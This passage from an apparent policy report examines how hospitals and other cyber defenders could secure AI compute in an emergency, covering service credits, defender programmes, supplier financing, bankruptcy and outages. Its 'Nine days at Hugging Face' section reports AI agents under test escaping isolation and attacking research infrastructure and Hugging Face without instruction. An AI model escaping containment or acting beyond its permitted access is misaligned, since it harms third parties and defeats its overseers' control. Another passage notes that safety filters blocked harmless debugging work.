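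The customer could claim damages instead, if the contract allows it. Both companies' standard terms limit damages to 12 months of fees, which would be $1.2 million for a customer paying $100,000 a month. But both exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which is probably the first thing the hospital would need. The two sides must try to settle for 45 days with Anthropic, or 60 days with OpenAI, before arbitration can begin, and neither process would provide any compute during the attack.

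Because credits are capped, they discourage a provider from diverting a customer's capacity for a long period less than for a short one. Suppose a provider diverts the capacity to another buyer but continues to bill the customer for the month. Two days of capacity are worth about $6,700 at the customer's price, and the 10 percent credit costs $10,000, so the provider gains only if the other buyer pays more than one and a half times that price. Over 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, the capacity is worth about $63,000, and the provider would gain at any price above 40 percent of the customer's, even after paying a 25 percent credit. This calculation leaves out the customers a provider would lose by cheating them. In OpenAI's case, an arbitrator might also treat the diversion as wilful misconduct, which would remove the limit on damages.

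Some failures don't earn a credit. Redress Compliance points out that the Azure SLA measures only whether the service returned a response, however slowly, so a provider with too many customers can ration compute by making everyone wait, without owing a credit. OpenAI's Scale Tier includes a speed guarantee. For GPT-5.4, the speed must exceed 50 tokens per second 99 percent of the time, but OpenAI judges this by the median request in each five-minute period. Nearly half the requests could be much slower without counting as a failure. OpenAI offers no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode, and says that credits for missing the targets on older models may be available under eligible enterprise agreements.

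The wording can also mislead buyers. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated in January 2026, use "Service Credit" to mean a usage credit, not compensation for an outage.

### Why providers share machines

Providers have a good reason to pool capacity. Suppose 100 customers each need ten machines for only one hour in every ten, at random. Giving each customer its own machines would take 1,000, and on average 900 would be idle. If the customers share, 200 machines are enough unless more than 20 customers need them in the same hour, which would happen less than one hour in a thousand. The provider can therefore charge far less, and more customers can afford a reservation. Pooling also protects customers from small failures. When one machine breaks, the provider can move the work to another, whereas a customer with a single named server has to wait.

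Altman made a related argument for selling long-term commitments, saying that he expected the world to be short of capacity for some time and that the commitments would help OpenAI plan ahead. If they persuade OpenAI to build more, every customer benefits.

Customers object that the arithmetic works only if their needs are independent. If one software flaw exposes all 100 customers to attack in the same hour, they need 1,000 machines and there are only 200. The provider can give everyone a fifth of what they reserved, or serve 20 customers fully and turn away 80. Each customer paid for a guarantee the provider could have met on almost any other day, and none can see how many others have a claim on the same machines.

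Both sides are right, but about different events. Pooling is probably the better deal for a company worried about broken hardware or uneven demand. A hospital buying protection against a widespread attack should care much more about its place in the order of priority. It might also pay for a little separate capacity to keep its most urgent work going, even on a weaker model.

### Azure's priorities in March 2020

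Microsoft faced this choice when the pandemic sent office workers home in March 2020 and demand for its cloud rose sharply. The company announced that it would prioritize new capacity for first responders, health and emergency services, and critical government infrastructure. It gave the same priority to maintaining the basic functions of Teams, its meeting and messaging software, for people at home. Microsoft also limited free offers and restricted some resources for new subscriptions. Customers could ask for a higher limit, and Microsoft advised those it could not serve immediately to try another region.

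The order of priority applied to new capacity, so customers kept the machines they were already using. Azure's Reserved Instances gave less protection than their name suggests, because at that time they were mainly a discount for committing to one or three years. A customer who had a reservation but had not started the machine could still find the region full. Microsoft later introduced a separate product that reserves capacity.

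When demand for Microsoft's cloud surged in 2020, a hospital that needed more machines was near the front of the queue because of the work it did, ahead of an online retailer with a much larger contract. An AI provider might make the same choice in a cyberattack, and many people would want it to. But Microsoft announced its priorities after the surge had begun, which was too late for hospitals to plan around them.

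## Credits, access and response staff promised for emergencies

Microsoft announced its priorities after demand had surged. AI developers have since made defenders offers in advance, the largest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies mainly want defenders to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. That is probably the best use of the money, but a hospital already under attack needs something closer to an emergency service.

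### Anthropic's credits and access tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic would not release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that it added 150 organisations in June, some in healthcare, power and water. Others had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

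If $100 million in credits were split evenly among 200 organisations, each would get $500,000. Once the credits end, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. If the hospital's security software runs at ten times its normal volume during an attack, it reads 1.7 million tokens a minute and writes 50,000. That would cost about $70,000 a day, so $500,000 would last about a week. A careful team would make the money last longer by sending the expensive model only the hardest work. But "up to $100 million" is a maximum, and Anthropic did not say in its May 2026 progress report how much credit had been used.

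A defender also needs permission to use the model. In October Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme to three levels of access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. The target for these decisions is two weeks, but high demand is delaying reviews. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target for decision time. Glasswing members are moving to this level.

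If the hospital applied for Defense Access on Friday evening, it might have approval by Sunday, but a customer who buys Claude through a cloud company waits about five more business days for Mythos. On Amazon Bedrock, one of the main ways to buy Claude through AWS, Defense Access is currently open only to customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules. The hospital can still use the generally available models, which need no approval, to sort security alerts and patch known problems.

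A Glasswing member could also lose Anthropic's Specialized Access by adding too many staff during an attack. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users, and every administrator counts towards the total. If an organisation using Anthropic's own console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI began with a smaller scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants in April, and the company backed the scheme with $10 million in credits, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red lets approved organisations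 use specialised cyber models.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. It gives priority to organisations such as water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. A hospital with a small security team could qualify as an organisation with limited resources. But OpenAI warns on the application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying "does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, partner services, or a particular timeline".

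The closest example of emergency help predates this announcement. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. The company reports that teams used the help to check their systems and develop patches while the water kept running. It does not say how long after the attacks it made the offer, how much was used, or whether the $1 million limit applied to each utility or to all of them together.

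The evidence of delivery is better in Europe. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in widely used router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine on 23 September, and Ukraine was using it by November. These are OpenAI's own accounts of its successes, but outsiders can check the published fixes.

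The table applies the five test questions to the three main programmes.

| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much? | Up to $100 million in credits | Access only, no credits | $1 billion, including training and support |
| On what trigger? | Anthropic selects the member | Anthropic approves an application | OpenAI approves an application |
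| How soon? | Not stated | From a two-day target to no target | No guarantee |
| For how long? | The research preview, with no end date given | Until Anthropic narrows or withdraws it | Six months, as a target |
| With what remedy? | None stated | Reapply after seven days | None stated |

An attack is not one of the triggers, so a hospital with locked records fills in the same form as one with healthy systems. The six-month target also means that defenders may have used up the billion dollars by March 2027, in which case an emergency in April would need new money.

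### Credits don't buy a place in the queue

A usage credit covers the cost of a request. Providers decide separately whose requests run first, through usage limits, service tiers and reservations. A hospital with $500,000 in credits and no reservation waits with everyone else on its tier unless the terms of the credit give it priority. The Glasswing and Daybreak announcements include no such term. OpenAI's promise to "prioritize" essential services refers to who gets the subsidy.

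Credits can also lengthen the queue, because they encourage use without adding any chips. They cost the provider most when defenders need them most, which is a mild form of wrong-way risk. When machines are idle, a donated request costs little more than the electricity, but when every machine is busy, it displaces a request that somebody would have paid for. A billion dollars of access used evenly over six months would be about $5.5 million a day. OpenAI might be able to supply that from spare capacity in a quiet week, but during a surge it would have to turn away paying customers. A provider could still put defenders first, to protect its reputation or because a government asked.

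Providers could fix much of this problem with a short clause in their terms, promising requests from an organisation with a declared incident the same priority as requests on reserved capacity. This would slow service for other customers, so the provider would need to limit how many organisations could claim priority at once.

### More flaws found than fixed

Credits and access have led to the discovery of many software flaws. By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. The company's own scan of open-source projects had found 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75 of them.

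Later counts, which include flaws of every severity, are no more encouraging. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) found in June that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent, but Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone. Maintainers had been told of roughly 2,300, excluding withdrawn and duplicate reports, and had fixed about 9 percent of them.

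The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers. Most of the flaws seem to be real. Reviewers, nearly all from independent firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed 91 percent as genuine, although only 62 percent were as severe as the model had estimated.

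The shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Organisations that own the code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers using an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

OpenAI has also tried supplying repairs. In November it described a $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that produced patches for 948 potential problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. An OpenAI researcher said the company was giving "a significant amount" of its frontier compute to such work for free, but didn't say how much.

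All of this helps the hospital before an attack, because the hospital runs software that other people maintain. Once intruders are inside, the hospital needs someone to find and remove them.

### Who would answer the call

Both companies give less detail about response staff than about money. OpenAI promises "technical support" and "hands-on assistance", but its Daybreak announcement doesn't specify how many responders it will provide, what hours they will cover or how quickly they will answer. OpenAI is piloting training and hands-on support with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which already helps public hospitals and local governments with security. That may be more useful in an emergency than contacting OpenAI directly, because the centre already provides incident response.

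Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so a developer can move staff on a large scale. But the transfer doesn't show how quickly the engineers became useful, or whether the company could have any of them working with an outside victim by the next morning. A product engineer may never have handled an intrusion, and would need permission to see the victim's systems.

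Governments can't hire experts quickly enough during an emergency. The Institute for Law and AI, which studies the legal side of AI policy, found that even expedited hiring in the US federal government takes three to six months. The June suspension would have ended long before the first new employee arrived. A government that wants experts within hours has to sign them up, vet them and agree on their pay in advance.

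There may also be too few people to vet defenders. Anthropic was already late with Red Team reviews in ordinary conditions. If thousands of organisations applied in the week after a major flaw became public, Defense Access reviews would probably take longer than the two-day target. The hospital should therefore apply now, set up its accounts and test them.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and code. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced when the models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

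The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI had unusually good information because the agents were running in its own test. A developer would probably take longer to recognise its model in an attack launched by a customer, and might never identify a model that the attacker had downloaded and run privately. If a developer promised help to anyone its models had harmed, a victim could be unable to prove that it qualified when it most needed help. Help would be released much sooner if it depended on the victim's condition instead, for example on a national cyber agency confirming a serious attack.

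Neither Glasswing nor Daybreak promises anything to an organisation attacked by the provider's own models. A provider whose models had attacked someone would also have a reason to keep its best staff for its own work. OpenAI had its own breach to investigate in July, so the staff who knew most about the agents were needed in two places. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admits that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. A company that underestimates its models is also likely to plan for too few responders.

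Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, have found that the triggers for a loss-of-control emergency, in which an AI system acts outside human control, are undefined. The Hugging Face attack shows why such triggers are hard to define. A trigger that required proof of an AI's involvement could not have been met until OpenAI traced the attack, which was over by then. One that covered any large intrusion would send AI specialists to many ordinary crimes. A workable plan might send a small team when investigators suspected an AI was involved and a larger one once they had evidence, though some trips would be wasted.

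### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies told the US government, which urged organisations on 2 December to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics. The two companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, according to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. But the National Security Agency, which handles US codes and signals intelligence, called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

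OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by a deadline they set themselves, the first half of 2027. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, they and six other technology companies write that they are "working to support organizations and governments" with the change. The statement gives no sum of money, number of staff or date for this support.

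If someone turned the weaknesses into a practical attack, a very large number of organisations would need new software in the same few weeks, and they would all want help from the same models and the same few specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic are tightening their safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop attacks on cryptography. This is sensible, but it could also block some harmless work, as the new filter on Fable 5 did with debugging. A hospital checking whether its own encryption was vulnerable might ask the kind of question the safeguards are meant to stop.

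## The suppliers and lenders behind a provider's capacity

Emergency credits and customer reservations depend on machines that AI developers mostly rent. If a supplier delivers late, ends a contract or goes bankrupt, the developer has less to give its own customers, whatever it promised them. Anthropic is the best-documented example because it had to describe its supply contracts to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and later amended.

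### Five contracts

The table lists the terms Tom's Hardware found in the October filing for the five largest deals with stated amounts. SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI business, formerly called xAI.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only on a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
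| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |

SpaceXAI can also end its contract on 90 days' notice. That contract matters more than its place in the table suggests because the money is due over less than three years. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that all five deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, so more than a third of that spending would go to SpaceXAI.

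SpaceX has its own use for the machines. It says in its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it uses its compute for its own AI products, including training its Grok 5 model at a site called Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. Ninety days' notice would still protect a hospital in the middle of an attack, but it would give Anthropic little time to replace a large part of its capacity.

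Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with cloud computing, and they are also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic also warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own and that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the three companies' clouds. A serious dispute with one of them could therefore reduce both Anthropic's compute and its sales.

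But these rivals also gain from Anthropic's success. Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models. So far, the reported problems have involved getting new capacity from the cloud companies. Withholding capacity already under contract could be a very costly breach for a supplier.

### Why the published totals differ

Reuters' $518 billion comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus and covers six partners. The figures in its report add up to that total: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip company AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals make up 80 percent of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic must pay regardless of use. The SpaceXAI and Microsoft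 deals had both grown by the October filing.

Later totals count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a draft that Reuters reported in September |
| $542 to $567 billion | $417 billion in agreements, plus $125 to $150 billion of capacity due in 2028 to 2031 |
| More than $750 billion | Cloud contracts in an October draft, including deals still under negotiation |
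| $782 to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named in the public filing, which mixes minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, published on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total on 10 November |

The second row comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article. The summary dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is probably a mistake. The Google and Amazon commitments began in spring 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchases at the end of 2025 at only about $55 billion, excluding leases.

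Even Anthropic's own total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The total also includes payments as late as 2045, which makes it a poor comparison for a ten-year figure.

The timing of the payments is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can keep its promises. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. If both figures are right, Anthropic will owe an average of roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

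### Machines that arrive late, and machines that stand idle

Long contracts can leave a developer with too little computing capacity or too much. If the machines arrive late, the developer cannot serve customers who are ready to pay. If the machines arrive on time but demand is lower than expected, a take-or-pay contract still requires the developer to pay for the unused capacity.

Anthropic warns that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, and that chips and data-centre equipment could run short. Some of its contracts limit the cost of a delay. Nscale, a cloud company due to supply up to $44.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic and Lambda, a similar supplier, can each end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion deal if Lambda does not secure the lease on its building in time. These terms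 don't provide replacement machines, and because Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it can't easily fill a large gap with another long-term order.

A provider can buy short-term capacity, but at a higher price. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue grew by 47 percent over the same period. Anthropic could afford that loss, and the purchase shows that a rich developer can find extra machines in an ordinary shortage, but it might find far fewer if every developer were looking in the same week.

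The Amazon contract shows the opposite risk. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of its $110 billion minimum, it would still owe the other $30 billion. Anthropic owes its suppliers a total of $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace (about $68 billion). If revenue fell by a third, these payments alone would exceed revenue by around $25 billion.

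Anthropic would then have idle machines that it could lend in an emergency, but perhaps not for long. Its managers would want to cut costs, and they would start with the contracts that are easiest to cancel. The SpaceXAI deal would be an obvious choice. After 90 days, much of the spare capacity could belong to someone else.

### Chips that belong to a leasing company

Anthropic will lease, rather than own, many of the chips it is ordering. In a deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new *special-purpose company*, which exists only to hold the assets and debts of one deal. The company will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, and use the rent to repay the lenders. These details come from UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in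 data center commitments* (2026), another summary of Fortune's reporting. In deals like this, the lenders' *collateral*, the property they can claim if the borrower defaults, is usually the equipment and the right to the rent.

Broadcom shares the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment sells for. If *D* is the outstanding amount and *P* is the sale price, Broadcom pays

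0.725 × *D* − *P*

or nothing if the result is negative. Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sell for $15 billion. Broadcom pays $14 billion, which brings the total recovered to $29 billion, and the remaining $11 billion is a loss unless Anthropic's estate can pay some of it. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

An earlier deal worked in much the same way. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* reports that a special-purpose company borrowed roughly $35 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the debt. The debt is on the leasing company's books, so Anthropic's own borrowing doesn't include it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes about $31 billion of senior notes with Broadcom's support and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Holders of the junior notes would probably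 lose money first.

After a default, the owner of leased equipment can usually end the lease, repossess the equipment, sell it or lease it to someone else, and claim the unpaid rent. A bankruptcy filing delays this, because US law automatically stops creditors from seizing property that the bankrupt company is using. In a reorganisation, the company normally has to start paying the rent again after 60 days, even if it has not decided whether to keep the lease. A court could also find that the lease was in fact a loan secured on the chips, which would make it easier for Anthropic to keep them and renegotiate the debt.

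Lenders might prefer to leave the chips where they are in any case. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warns that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's processors, because fewer companies can use them. A new user would also need a building with enough power. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic secures some of its sites separately from the chips, including about 401 megawatts in Kentucky on a twenty-year lease from TeraWulf, a data-centre company. Lenders who removed the chips would lose a working installation, so they might well do better by accepting a lower rent from Anthropic.

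Broadcom's two guarantees total as much as $72 billion. Their weakness is again wrong-way risk, which Broadcom bears as the insurer. Anthropic would be most likely to default in a general slump in AI, when its chips would also sell for the least. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

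Anthropic's financing could also get more expensive when it is short of money. It can pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that the holder can turn into shares. The interest rate is normally 9 percent, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 15 percent below the market price of the shares.

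### What a prepaid customer can claim

Suppose the hospital has paid $1.2 million in advance for a year of reserved capacity, and its provider files for bankruptcy after three months. The hospital has paid for $900,000 of service that it has not yet received.

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while it reorganises its debts. With the court's approval, it can choose which of its *executory contracts* to keep, meaning those under which both sides still owe something substantial. To keep a contract, it must make good its past defaults and show that it can perform in future. It can usually also transfer the contract to a buyer of the business.

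If the provider rejects the contract, the law treats this as a breach that happened just before the filing. The hospital can claim damages, but only as an unsecured creditor, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If unsecured creditors got 20 cents on the dollar, the hospital would recover $180,000 of its $900,000, possibly years later. The Bankruptcy Code gives some priority to deposits from individuals buying for personal or household use, but a hospital would not qualify.

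Prepaying also weakens the hospital's position. If a hospital that has paid in full owes nothing more, courts usually don't treat the contract as executory, and the hospital has only an unsecured claim. The managers of a bankrupt provider also have little financial reason to serve a customer who will bring in no new money, and would rather serve one who pays monthly. A hospital worried about its provider's insolvency should therefore pay for short periods at a time, even if it loses a discount.

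In a Chapter 11 case, the provider can often delay deciding whether to keep the contract until the court approves a plan for the whole company, although the hospital can ask the judge to set an earlier deadline. A clause letting the hospital end the contract because of the bankruptcy is usually unenforceable. If the provider rejects the contract, the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer that has licensed software or other intellectual property keep using it. But the Code doesn't force the provider to keep running a service, so this right is of little use to a customer who has no copy of the model.

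### Two cloud companies that failed

The British IT company 2e2, which ran data centres for other businesses, went into administration, a UK insolvency procedure, in January 2013. It didn't have enough money to keep the data centres running, so the administrators asked their customers for about £960,000. Customers had to pay extra for a service they already had contracts for, with smaller ones charged £4,000 each and larger ones £40,000, plus tax. The administrators also warned that getting everyone's data out could take up to 16 weeks, and customers had no guaranteed period in which to leave. Daisy Group, a telecoms company, soon took over running the data centres.

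UKCloud, which supplied cloud services to British public bodies, fared differently when a court ordered its liquidation in October 2022. The Official Receiver, a government officer, became the liquidator, and managers from the accounting firm EY helped keep the service running while customers moved elsewhere. The government appears to have covered the shortfall, though it is less clear how much this cost or how long each customer had to move. The government had a strong reason to prevent a sudden shutdown because public bodies depended on UKCloud.

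In both cases, the machines stayed on because somebody found money quickly. An American provider in Chapter 11 would normally borrow it from a lender who gets priority over older debts. A large AI developer could not raise the money from its customers as 2e2's administrators did. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers alone cost Anthropic about $13 million a day. British insolvency law also differs from American law, so the two cases are better evidence of the practical difficulties than of a customer's rights.

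### How likely a failure is

Anthropic is far from insolvent. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its public offering and a private sale to business partners then raised about $107 billion before fees. Anthropic probably received nearly all of that, since other shareholders were selling less than 3 percent of the public offering described in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

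That makes nearly $240 billion. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could meet its compute commitments for more than two years, not counting salaries and other costs. Insolvency is therefore very unlikely to cause a sudden loss of service in the near future. Rating agencies are less certain about the longer term and rate Anthropic's bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter thezvi.

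Anthropic's customers would have some protection if the company failed. Its revenue was almost seven times the cost of serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so in bankruptcy it could probably stop much of its research and still run Claude at a profit. It could also use Chapter 11 to reject supply contracts it no longer needed, leaving the suppliers with unsecured claims. Safety research would be at greater risk than service to customers, because it brings in no money directly.

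Using several suppliers makes a sudden loss of capacity less likely. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across four families of chips, and it leases some equipment directly so that it depends less on rival cloud companies. But the suppliers are less independent than they look. About half of the money in Tom's Hardware's total is for TPUs, which Google designs. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all invested in the private share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These investors have good reason to help Anthropic through a bad year of its own, but they might be much less able to in a slump that hurt them all.

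Smaller companies in the chain may be more likely to fail. If Lambda or Nscale went bankrupt under US law, Anthropic, like the hospital, would have to wait to learn whether its supplier would keep their contract.

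## Outages, power shortages and physical damage that hit several providers

A well-funded provider can still lose a data centre, a network or its electricity. AI services have small failures every week, and the companies publish enough about them to show how often two providers fail on the same day. Large failures are much rarer, so the evidence on them comes from a few cases, mostly in ordinary cloud computing.

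### How often AI services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compiles the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI reported on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The data cover eight services and start in February 2021 for OpenAI's API and July 2023 for Anthropic's services. More than 90 percent of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6 to 8 percent lasted longer than a day. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives more recent figures from the same companies' status pages.

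| Service | Median time to fix an incident, to August 2024 | Average availability, to August 2024 | Availability, 90 days to early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79 minutes | 99.66% | 99.64% |
| OpenAI API | 74 minutes | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| Claude (website) | 56 minutes | 99.84% | 99.40% |
| Anthropic API | 46 minutes | 99.92% | 99.50% |

Over 90 days, 99.5 percent uptime means almost 11 hours of downtime, and 99.94 percent means about 78 minutes. Anthropic's services seem to have become less reliable as demand grew, though 90 days is a short sample. The companies also report their own uptime, and OpenAI's status page showed 100 percent for Codex the day after an outage that affected four Codex components.

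A customer choosing a backup needs to know how often two services fail together. At Anthropic, 72 percent of incidents affected all three of the company's services, so switching from Claude's website to its API would seldom have helped. OpenAI kept its services better separated, and 58 percent of its incidents affected only one.

ChatGPT and Claude outages may coincide more often than chance would predict, although Chu and colleagues see no correlation between companies and suggest using one provider as the other's backup. In their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one. ChatGPT had outages on 11 percent of all days, so chance alone would produce about three shared days, with a roughly 4 percent probability of seven or more. The overlap may be partly because both companies have more incidents on weekdays.

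The APIs did better, and they matter more to the hospital because its security software would use them. OpenAI's API failed on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. A second provider was therefore good protection against the everyday outages of 2023 and 2024.

The big cloud companies are more reliable than the AI services that run on them. According to Runtime's *All gas, no brakes = crashes*, the three largest cloud companies averaged about 99.97 percent uptime in 2024, or two and a half hours of downtime. But when a large cloud region fails, it affects thousands of businesses at once.

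### AWS in October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions, the largest of which is in Northern Virginia. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault there started an outage that lasted about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The AI search service Perplexity also went down.

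AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans that match addresses to machines, and three copies of a second program apply them. One copy was running unusually slowly when another applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its own outdated one, because it had checked only at the start whether its plan was current. The clean-up deleted the outdated plan, along with every address for the database in the affected region. The software couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

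The database, DynamoDB, was back in under three hours, but problems with starting new machines lasted much longer. AWS rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers. A management system holds a lease on each server, which it has to keep renewing, and it can start a new machine only on a server with a current lease. Renewing the leases required DynamoDB, so they began to expire while it was down. Customers who tried to start a machine got an "insufficient capacity" error, although the servers were switched on and working.

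When the database returned, the management system had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers find the cause |
| 2:25 am | The addresses are back, but new machines still fail to start |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit requests and begin restarting the management system |
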